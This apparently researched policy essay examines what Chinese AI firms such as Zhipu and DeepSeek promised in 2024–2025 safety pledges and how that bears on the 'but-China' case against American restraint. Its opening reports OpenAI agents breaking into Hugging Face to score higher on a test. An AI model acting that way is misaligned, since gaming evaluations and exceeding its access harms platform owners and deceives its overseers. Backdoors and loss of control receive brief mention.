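# Chinese AI developers' voluntary safety pledges in the argument that America cannot slow down because of China

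## Why would a Chinese safety pledge matter to the case against American restraint?

In 2024, Chinese AI developers signed two sets of safety commitments. In May, Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models and is also known as Z.ai, became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), at the AI Seoul Summit. In December, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the Chinese industry pledge), issued by a Chinese industry group, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Both are voluntary public promises, which no law requires companies to make and no court enforces.

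Chinese safety pledges bear on a dispute in the United States over whether to slow AI development. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to score higher on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace its development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and some of his researchers went further. The usual objection to slowing down is competition from China. President Trump rejected calls for a pause because restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), calls this America's favorite "but-China" argument.

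The competition argument is that American AI developers should not slow, limit or withhold AI development on their own, because Chinese developers would not do the same and would gain the lead. If Chinese developers have promised restraint, the argument looks weaker, but how much weaker depends on which of its steps the promises affect.

### Some terms

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what level of each it considers intolerable. At that level, called the risk threshold, the developer promises to add safeguards or stop. DeepSeek published a safety framework at the start of December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as Ma reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), an article in the state-run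 Global Times. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, risks and tests. The one for Tencent's Hy4 model runs to 81 pages. Open weights are model parameters that a developer has published for download. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers if it discovers a problem, but it can't control the use of weights it has published. It therefore needs to know before publishing them whether the model has crossed a threshold.

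### The argument in four premises

The competition argument runs as follows.

1. Restraint costs time. A developer that slows down, or holds a model back, gives up months of progress.
2. Chinese developers will not restrain themselves.
3. The lead in AI therefore passes to China.
4. A Chinese lead is worse than the risks that American restraint would have avoided.

So American developers should not restrain themselves alone.

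Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a version of this argument in a post on X on December 6, 2026. International Business Times printed the post in *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", and the chances of a lasting one even lower, but he wrote that "we should try".

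Amodei is a useful case because he has himself argued for slowing down. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic took the first step alone. In late November it disclosed a training delay, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), and it now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. All of these measures are unilateral restraint, though on a small scale.

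The first premise limits the scale, because it is a matter of degree. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to the September essay, summarizes Amodei's position as being that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Estimates of that lead vary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Amodei thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne ran as *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). If he and Sacks are both roughly right, a pause long enough to deliver that benefit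 would use up more than the entire American lead, though a two-week wait would not.

The third premise, that China would overtake America if America slowed down, assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace when American ones slowed. The online essay *America First* discusses a view common among American AI companies, that Chinese laboratories advance partly by distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. If that dependence is strong, slowing the public American models would slow the Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation. It also credits Chinese teams with techniques that American laboratories have since adopted, so the dependence can't be total. Still, anyone who complains that Chinese developers copy American models needs to explain how those developers would race ahead without them.

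Amodei gives two reasons for the fourth premise, both quoted by Bauschard. Chinese projects would run risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if the projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic likewise states as a principle, in its essay on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this kind of reasoning to a zero-sum belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in factories, vehicles and hospitals. On this view, a lead matters only where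 it lets one side do something the other cannot counter.

A Chinese pledge bears directly on only the second of these four premises, that Chinese developers will not take the precautions that American ones take. It doesn't change how many months a safety test takes in San Francisco, how much Chinese models depend on American ones, or what a Chinese lead would mean for the military balance. If Chinese developers kept serious safety promises, Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead, which is part of the fourth premise, would also lose force, but only because that reason assumes the second premise.

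### Not first, or not at all

The claim that Chinese developers will not restrain themselves can mean two things. The weak form is that no Chinese company will hold back while American companies keep going. The strong form is that Chinese companies will not hold back whatever America does, so if every American laboratory stopped training tomorrow, the Chinese ones would use the time to overtake them.

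The weak and strong forms of the argument support different policies. Someone who accepts only the weak form has a reason not to stop alone and an equally good reason to propose that both countries stop together. Someone who accepts the strong form would see that proposal as a waste of time or, worse, a trap.

Game theory has a standard model for each form of the argument. Axios described the laboratories' choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A Chinese developer in that position fits the strong form. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, instead describes a footrace with a great prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser, which the runners may agree to cancel. A runner who is far ahead has little reason to agree, but if the runners are level, each has to take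 the possibility of losing seriously, and canceling looks better to both. A runner who would gladly stop if the other did too is playing what game theorists call an assurance game, which fits the weak form.

A credible voluntary promise can help in an assurance game, where the players mainly lack confidence in each other, but a promise without enforcement changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side still gains by breaking it. So whether the pledges could matter at all depends partly on which game Chinese developers are in, and we can't tell that from the texts of the pledges.

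A little algebra shows where the evidence would enter. Let *p* be the probability that Chinese developers hold back if American developers do. Let *G* be America's gain from joint restraint and *L* its loss from restraining alone, each measured against carrying on as now. On average, American restraint pays when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If falling behind would be four times as bad as joint restraint would be good, *p* has to be above 80 percent for restraint to pass the test. In the strong form of the argument, *p* is close to zero, so restraint fails unless *G* is enormous. The weak form concerns the probability that Chinese developers hold back while American ones do *not*, which can be close to zero even when *p* is high. America can also partly choose the size of *L*. A short pause that American companies would end if nobody followed has a much smaller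 *L* than an open-ended one, so it requires much less confidence that China will follow.

Amodei's "we should try" makes sense only if the strong form might be false. His "very low" is an estimate of the chance that a verifiable global pause comes about and lasts, not of *p*, so it doesn't commit him to the strong form. Such a pause depends on Washington as well as Beijing, and Trump has already said no. In what Amodei calls the more realistic scenario, democracies regulate the pace of their own companies, while chip export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation slow China from outside. But China also "slows itself down a bit", because the Party sees AI as a political threat, much as it once saw its own technology companies. That would be Chinese restraint without a matching American pause, and anyone who expects even a little of it doesn't hold the strong form, and holds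 the weak one with an exception.

His position has also been less steady than the December post suggests. A week earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a verified pause that included China would address that concern. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, count equally against a global pause and an American one. In June, Anthropic had said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

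Chinese officials have so far neither accepted nor refused. Asked about Amodei's post on December 8, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus and for measures to keep AI from getting out of control. Her reported remarks did not mention a pause. The reaction in September was harsher. The commerce ministry took Amodei's first essay as proof that America wanted technological hegemony, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while advocating limits on chips and computing power to hold China back. His objection suggests that *p* depends partly on what America proposes. Chinese developers might match a slowdown that America offered by itself but refuse one that came with tighter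 export controls.

### Sincere, kept, sufficient

People who argue about the pledges tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether the companies meant what they signed. Outsiders can only guess, since a company can make friendly statements without meaning them. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that making self-improving AI safe will require international cooperation, but he could have said so out of concern or for good publicity. Sincerity may matter less than it seems, though. Thorbecke points out that the Chinese government, which is preoccupied with control, has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that might threaten the Party's power. A company that signed only to please officials may still keep its word because those officials insist on it.

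Another question is whether the companies keep the pledges. The evidence includes whether they have safety frameworks, what system cards they publish, and whether they have held back any models. A company can make a pledge sincerely and still skip the tests because it is short of staff or a rival is about to release a model.

The last question is whether American restraint would be safe if the companies did keep their promises, and a perfect record on the other two would not be enough to answer it. The promises cover testing, reporting and risk thresholds, but not speed. A Chinese developer could publish a framework, test every model against it, stay below every threshold and still overtake an American company that had paused. Some developers also never signed. The Internet Governance Project, a critic of Anthropic's proposal, argues in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that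 an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that some of them don't want to. Conversely, if Chinese progress really does depend heavily on American models, American restraint might be fairly safe even if every Chinese signatory broke its promise.

Much of the disagreement arises because people answer one of these questions with evidence about another. Thorbecke says that recent Chinese safety work is "punching holes" in the but-China argument, citing Tencent's system card, Zhipu's decision to release the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages, and laboratory research on loss of control. These examples are good evidence that Chinese developers do some safety work, but they provide little evidence about whether those developers would slow down if American ones did, which is the part of the second premise that Trump's objection depends on.

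## What did Zhipu and the other Chinese developers promise?

In 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to promise that it would stop developing a model under some conditions. The other 16 companies that signed the Chinese industry pledge promised to test their models, protect their data and tell the public about risks, but they did not promise to stop development. In February 2025, two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, made the same promise as Zhipu.

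Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and the company began releasing its GLM language models in March 2021. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investors valued it at $7 billion at the listing and at about $65 billion by July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, roughly level with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Zhipu's promises therefore come from one of the companies that American developers worry about.

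Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments on May 21, 2024. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, came with "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", and he called for measures to align AI systems with human values (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). His statement didn't mention thresholds or stopping, but the text Zhipu signed covers both.

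### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments with 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

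The framework has to describe how a signatory will assess the risks of its models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The signatory also sets risk thresholds, explains how it chose them, gives specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models come to the thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the signatory may continue only if it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk back below that threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

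That promise does not depend on what competitors do, so a company that kept it would shelve a dangerous model even if an American rival had just released a similar one. No other promise in the two 2024 texts comes as close to the restraint that proponents of the competition argument say Chinese developers will not show.

The promise is also narrow. The company chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are enough. It should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Any signatory may change its approach later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

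The definition of frontier AI narrows the promise further. The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, they don't cover a model that is six months behind the leaders, which is about where CAISI placed GLM-5.2. The promise to stop would then not apply to Zhipu until it caught up, which is also when the promise would matter most to the competition argument. A looser reading is more natural, since Zhipu would hardly have signed a document that it thought didn't cover any of its models, but a company looking for an excuse could still use the literal wording.

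The signatories promised to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except for details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments. So even if Zhipu kept every promise, Beijing might learn much more than Washington about how it did so, which matters to Americans who want to rely on those promises.

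The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices. They said they would have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behavior. They would protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and help users recognize AI-generated sound and images.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the others' absence didn't necessarily show a lack of interest. Singer hoped that more of them would sign at Paris. On February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added four companies to the list of signatories: Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic,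 and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax makes models that handle several media and chatbots that play characters, while 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, specializes in open-source language models (MLex, 2025).

That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025, according to a table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The table lists Zhipu as having published a framework, but a month earlier Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

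### The Chinese industry pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued the Chinese pledge on December 24, 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted it. AGORA's English text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists the signatories by their legal names, and some are hard to recognize. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

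The large model developers that signed are DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. Four older AI companies signed too: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm. The remaining signatories are Ant Group, the cybersecurity company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun did not sign the Chinese pledge. Seven of nine leading Chinese developers did, if Volcano Engine's signature counts for ByteDance as a whole. Only two of the nine, Zhipu and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments. The research firm SemiAnalysis drew up the list of nine in 2026 for a different purpose, and it is printed in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

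But a missing signature is weak evidence about what a company's people think. In July 2025, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by Chinese and Western experts calling for verifiable red lines on AI behavior. The statement appears in *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization.

The pledge has six commitments. Under the first, each company names a leader responsible for safety, sets up a specialized team and manages risk throughout the development and use of its models. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate safety measures when it releases open-source models. Under the second, experts red-team each model before its release or update. For large models, the companies give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education,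 healthcare, finance and law.

The third and fourth commitments deal with information security, and much of what they cover would apply equally to a bank or a hospital. The companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data to change how a model behaves, and to encrypt users' data and restrict access to it. They also promise to monitor the hardware and software that their AI systems run on, to stage mock attacks against them, and to have an emergency plan that includes who is responsible for what.

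The fifth commitment is to be open about the companies' safety measures and their models' capabilities, suitable uses, limits and risks. The sixth is to research the safety of new applications, especially agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied AI, such as robots. The companies promise to look for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in such systems and to share their findings with the public.

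The pledge has no deadline, but CAICT soon asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. CAICT cited the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged the companies to share their own risk evaluation methods, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The drafters evidently knew the American frameworks well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the differences between the two texts.

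### The two texts compared

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge, because the two make similar promises and sometimes use identical words. The table lists the main clauses.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese industry pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | By staff and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts, before every release or update |
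| Transparency | Report abilities, limits and suitable uses, and how the company carries out the commitments | Report abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety measures; warn of risks in model documents, service agreements or elsewhere |
| Published safety framework | Due before the Paris summit | No such duty |
| Risk baselines and thresholds | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, with no duty to explain or publish them |
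| Promise to stop | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | None |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data security | No clause on training data or users' data | Protection against poisoning, encryption, access controls |
| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Monitoring of hardware and software, mock attacks, emergency plans |
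| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialized team |

The Chinese signatories didn't say what they would do if a model went past the risk baseline, although a baseline sounds much like a risk threshold and a company could treat it as one. The word "realistic" doesn't set a demanding standard either. CAICT's later version of the text prints the Chinese phrase beside the English. The Chinese means something closer to "in line with actual needs", and each company judges its own needs.

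Suppose a developer finds, a week before launch, that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and that retraining cannot remove the ability. A Seoul signatory should already have a threshold that covers this case, and it must not release the model if its other safeguards also fail. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge has met its duty to test the model, and must then follow its own risk-management procedure and warn the public. If it plans to publish the weights, it must also take "appropriate" measures. It could still publish them without clearly breaking its pledge, although a strict reader could argue that the only appropriate measure is to keep them private.

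The Chinese pledge also gives less guidance about which risks to look for. The Seoul signatories didn't list the severe risks either, but they promised to concentrate on them. The Chinese companies promised to start testing in fields such as medicine, law and finance, where an unreliable product would harm its users. Those tests are useful, but a model could pass them and still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist.

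The Chinese pledge mostly adds commitments on data and infrastructure. It also has a short clause on open source, which matters because a developer can't recall published weights and the Seoul text has no separate rule for open models. But the Chinese pledge lacks the stopping point included in the Seoul text. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both. DeepSeek, whose open models did the most to alarm Washington, signed only the Chinese pledge.

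Singer suggests a political reason for leaving out red lines. The Chinese government wants AI to help the economy and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, doesn't want to appear to overregulate, and red lines might have given that impression. That may well explain why an industry body linked to a ministry left them out, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies couldn't accept them. Zhipu had accepted them seven months earlier, and MiniMax and 01.AI did so less than seven weeks after signing the Chinese pledge.

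For the competition argument, it matters whether developers have promised only to take precautions or also to give something up. The Chinese pledge requires a little restraint, because testing a model before release takes time. Only the Seoul commitments require a developer to abandon a model it has already paid to build, and only three Chinese companies have agreed to that. The 17 signatures therefore don't show that all those companies have promised to stop at dangerous thresholds.

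### The July 2025 revision

On July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) released a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CAICT led the release, and Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another government-affiliated think tank, took part. CnAISDA is a network of eight universities, laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the eight members, none of which is a company that signed the December pledge. DigiChina also notes that Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, which may be why the framework's English title has both.

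The first five commitments stayed the same. The revised sixth asks companies to study how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. Concordia AI points out that the revision doesn't define these risks and drops the earlier references to agents and embodied AI. It also drops the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the December pledge came to mentioning loss of control. The new text is therefore stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control. At the same session, the head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the revised pledge did not include a clause on this.

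The revision added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. Companies promise to join global discussions of AI safety and share what they learn about identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise to teach the public about AI and help narrow the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't. The revision did not add thresholds, a duty to publish a safety framework or a promise to stop.

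Foreign readers were part of the intended audience. The English version describes commitments to self-discipline as essential for gaining the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only the trust of society. The difference suggests that the drafters expected people outside China to use the text as evidence. That doesn't make the promises insincere, since a company that wants customers abroad has a reason to keep promises made to foreigners.

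It is unclear who has agreed to the revised text. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader objected in a comment on their article that there had been no second round to sign, only a plan for follow-up work by the AIIA. The other evidence mostly supports the reader. CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), counts 22 signatories of the December 2024 pledge and describes the July framework separately, without giving a number of signatories. Concordia AI likewise found five new names added to the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. So DeepSeek was still a signatory of the pledge, and its absence from the revised text is probably not evidence that it had changed its mind. None of the five new signatories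 is among SemiAnalysis's nine leading developers, so Moonshot and StepFun were still missing.

In November 2026, CAICT and 19 other organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, issued a self-discipline convention on AI agents, a subject the July revision had dropped. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including stronger security and better internal oversight. None is a promise to hold back an agent, and one is to speed up the use of agents in industry.

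## Do those who argue from competition dismiss the pledges or ignore them?

Those who argue from competition mostly ignore the pledges. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance, the White House and OpenAI each made the case for American leadership in AI without mentioning what Chinese developers had promised. The most detailed argument for distrusting the Chinese industry pledge comes from Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, who was writing about censorship, not about whether America should slow down.

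### The main statements of the argument

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an early version of the argument in June 2023. He wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI, according to Guzman's *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023), but he made an exception for China. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it and the West would not. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to spread its AI wherever it ran 5G networks, lent money for infrastructure or supplied apps such as TikTok. He had no pledge to mention, because Zhipu signed at Seoul almost a year later. A pledge might not have reassured him, because he feared that the Party would use AI successfully, and a Chinese model that passed every safety test would be at least as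 useful to it as one that failed.

Vance had a better opportunity to address the pledges, because he spoke at the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks. In his *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He made four main points, about American technology, regulation, ideological bias and jobs, without mentioning a Chinese pledge, and he didn't name China. He spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and warned other countries that partnering with them was never worth it. His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, but anyone who accepts the warning will probably give little weight to a Chinese company's safety promise.

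The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, doesn't mention any Chinese safety pledge. It does address some risks, proposing research into why models behave as they do, government tests of whether frontier models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The White House also wrote that the risks in American frontier models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. It therefore expected Chinese developers to reach dangerous capabilities, so what those developers had promised to do at that point was relevant to the plan.

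The plan mainly asks CAISI, the agency that later assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to check whether Chinese models repeat Party talking points and censor their answers, and to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. Neither task would reveal whether a developer had kept a promise about dangerous capabilities. CAISI could learn more about that by testing whether the models it already examines will help with a nerve agent.

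The White House comes closest to judging voluntary pledges when it complains in its plan about vague "codes of conduct" that, in its view, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. But it is criticizing proposals from international bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, and the plan doesn't name the Seoul commitments.

OpenAI had more reason to know about the pledges, since it had signed the Seoul commitments alongside Zhipu. In March 2025, Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the government the company's proposals for the plan. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025) described DeepSeek as state-controlled and warned that the Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. He didn't mention in the letter that DeepSeek had signed the Chinese industry pledge less than three months earlier.

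Lehane also argued that AI laws passed by American states help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. His argument is a legal version of the premise that Chinese developers will not restrain themselves. A voluntary pledge does little to answer it, because no court could enforce the one DeepSeek signed.

Three months later, OpenAI wrote about Zhipu itself in *Chinese Progress at the Front*, a newsletter item that Reuters dates to June 25, 2025 (*OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI*, 2025). Zhipu was offering governments in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa their own national language models, hardware built with Huawei, and advice on governance. OpenAI's analysts thought Zhipu aimed to tie these countries to Chinese systems before American or European rivals could reach them, and to show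 off a "responsible, transparent and audit-ready" Chinese alternative. OpenAI noticed some of Zhipu's safety work, including a content-safety laboratory in Dubai, but treated it as part of a sales campaign. It didn't mention that Zhipu had made the same promises as OpenAI at Seoul.

We can't infer from this that OpenAI thought Zhipu's signature was cosmetic. The item was about government contracts, and OpenAI may have considered the signature irrelevant or never thought of it. The same caution applies to Vance and the White House. Still, a reader deciding whether to trust Zhipu would have learned about its state funding and its meetings with Premier Li Qiang, but not about the public safety pledge that counted in its favor.

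Members of Congress and their witnesses have talked a lot about speed, chips and theft. On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urged the Senate Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach to AI (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz, said that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI execs to give Congress policy wishlist for beating China*, 2025). At a House hearing on DeepSeek the same year, one member told teenagers in the audience that the Chinese Communist Party had developed it (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*), although DeepSeek is a private company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, opened another hearing by declaring "a new Cold War" (Cheddar, *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*). He has also said that China will buy what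 American technology it can and steal the rest (South China Morning Post).

The witnesses have been more specific about chips. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap. David Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. This testimony is about how fast Chinese developers can go, which belongs to the third premise of the competition argument. A promise to test models for dangerous abilities has no effect on how many chips Huawei can make, so a witness discussing chips has little reason to mention it.

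One senior official has treated Chinese cooperation as possible. During President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a protocol on AI safety practices to keep frontier models away from non-state actors. He added that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", according to ClawdBytes' *US-China talks to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold* (2026).

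If Bessent is right, signs of Chinese cooperation are a reason not to slow down, because the cooperation would end when the American lead did. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai two months later, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and have paid more attention as those models have approached the frontier. On Lu's account, by contrast, a narrower American lead could make Beijing more willing to cooperate. Zhipu signed at Seoul when the American lead was wider than it is now, which fits Bessent's account slightly better, but one company's signature is weak evidence of a government's motives.

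### Reasons for distrust

Nothing enforces the Chinese developers' pledges, and the same is true of the Seoul commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic signed. A critic who wants to dismiss the pledges therefore needs some other reason to think a Chinese promise is worth less than an American one.

One reason to dismiss the pledges is OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies answer to the Party. Its note on Zhipu lists more than $1.4 billion of state-backed investment, numerous government contracts and a role in setting national AI standards. Lehane goes further, warning that the Party could turn DeepSeek's models against their users. In *OpenAI #11*, a commentary on the submission, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it can't alter downloaded copies or collect data from people who run them privately. He is right about existing copies, but DeepSeek could still train a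 hidden flaw into a model before publishing it. The White House wants CAISI to look for flaws of this kind.

If the Party can order DeepSeek to do harm, it can also order DeepSeek to ignore its own risk baseline. A company can then keep its promise only while the government approves, though officials could also insist that it do so. This kind of distrust is a reason to look at what Chinese officials want and to give less weight to what a chief executive says at a summit, but it isn't evidence that Chinese developers will race ahead.

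The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List on January 16, 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. American exporters need a license to send listed companies the technology that the department controls. OpenAI says the department's reason was that Zhipu was advancing China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The listing came almost eight months after Zhipu signed at Seoul and about three weeks after it signed the Chinese industry pledge.

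Military work by Chinese developers is a reason for Washington to withhold technology, and it matters to anyone who fears that a Chinese lead would upset the military balance, but we can learn much less from it about safety. The Seoul commitments don't forbid military work, and a company could help an army while refusing to publish a model that would help terrorists. The White House wants the American armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI", and that doesn't show that their suppliers are careless about catastrophic risks.

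The more hostile claim, that Chinese safety talk is meant to slow America down, is hard to find stated outright in the main texts. Vance told his audience to ask whose interests safety rules serve, but he suspected large companies that already dominate the market. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans who were "cutting each other off". He implied that American infighting helps China, but not that China encourages it.

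The evidence for such a plan is thin. The English version of the revised Chinese pledge does appeal to foreign readers, but there is a simpler explanation. OpenAI's analysts and Lu both think Chinese developers and officials want customers and influence abroad, and a reputation for safety helps win both. Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's September essay also counts against the plan. If Beijing were campaigning to slow its rival, it would have had good reason to praise at least the parts of the essay that didn't concern export controls.

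### Safety as political control

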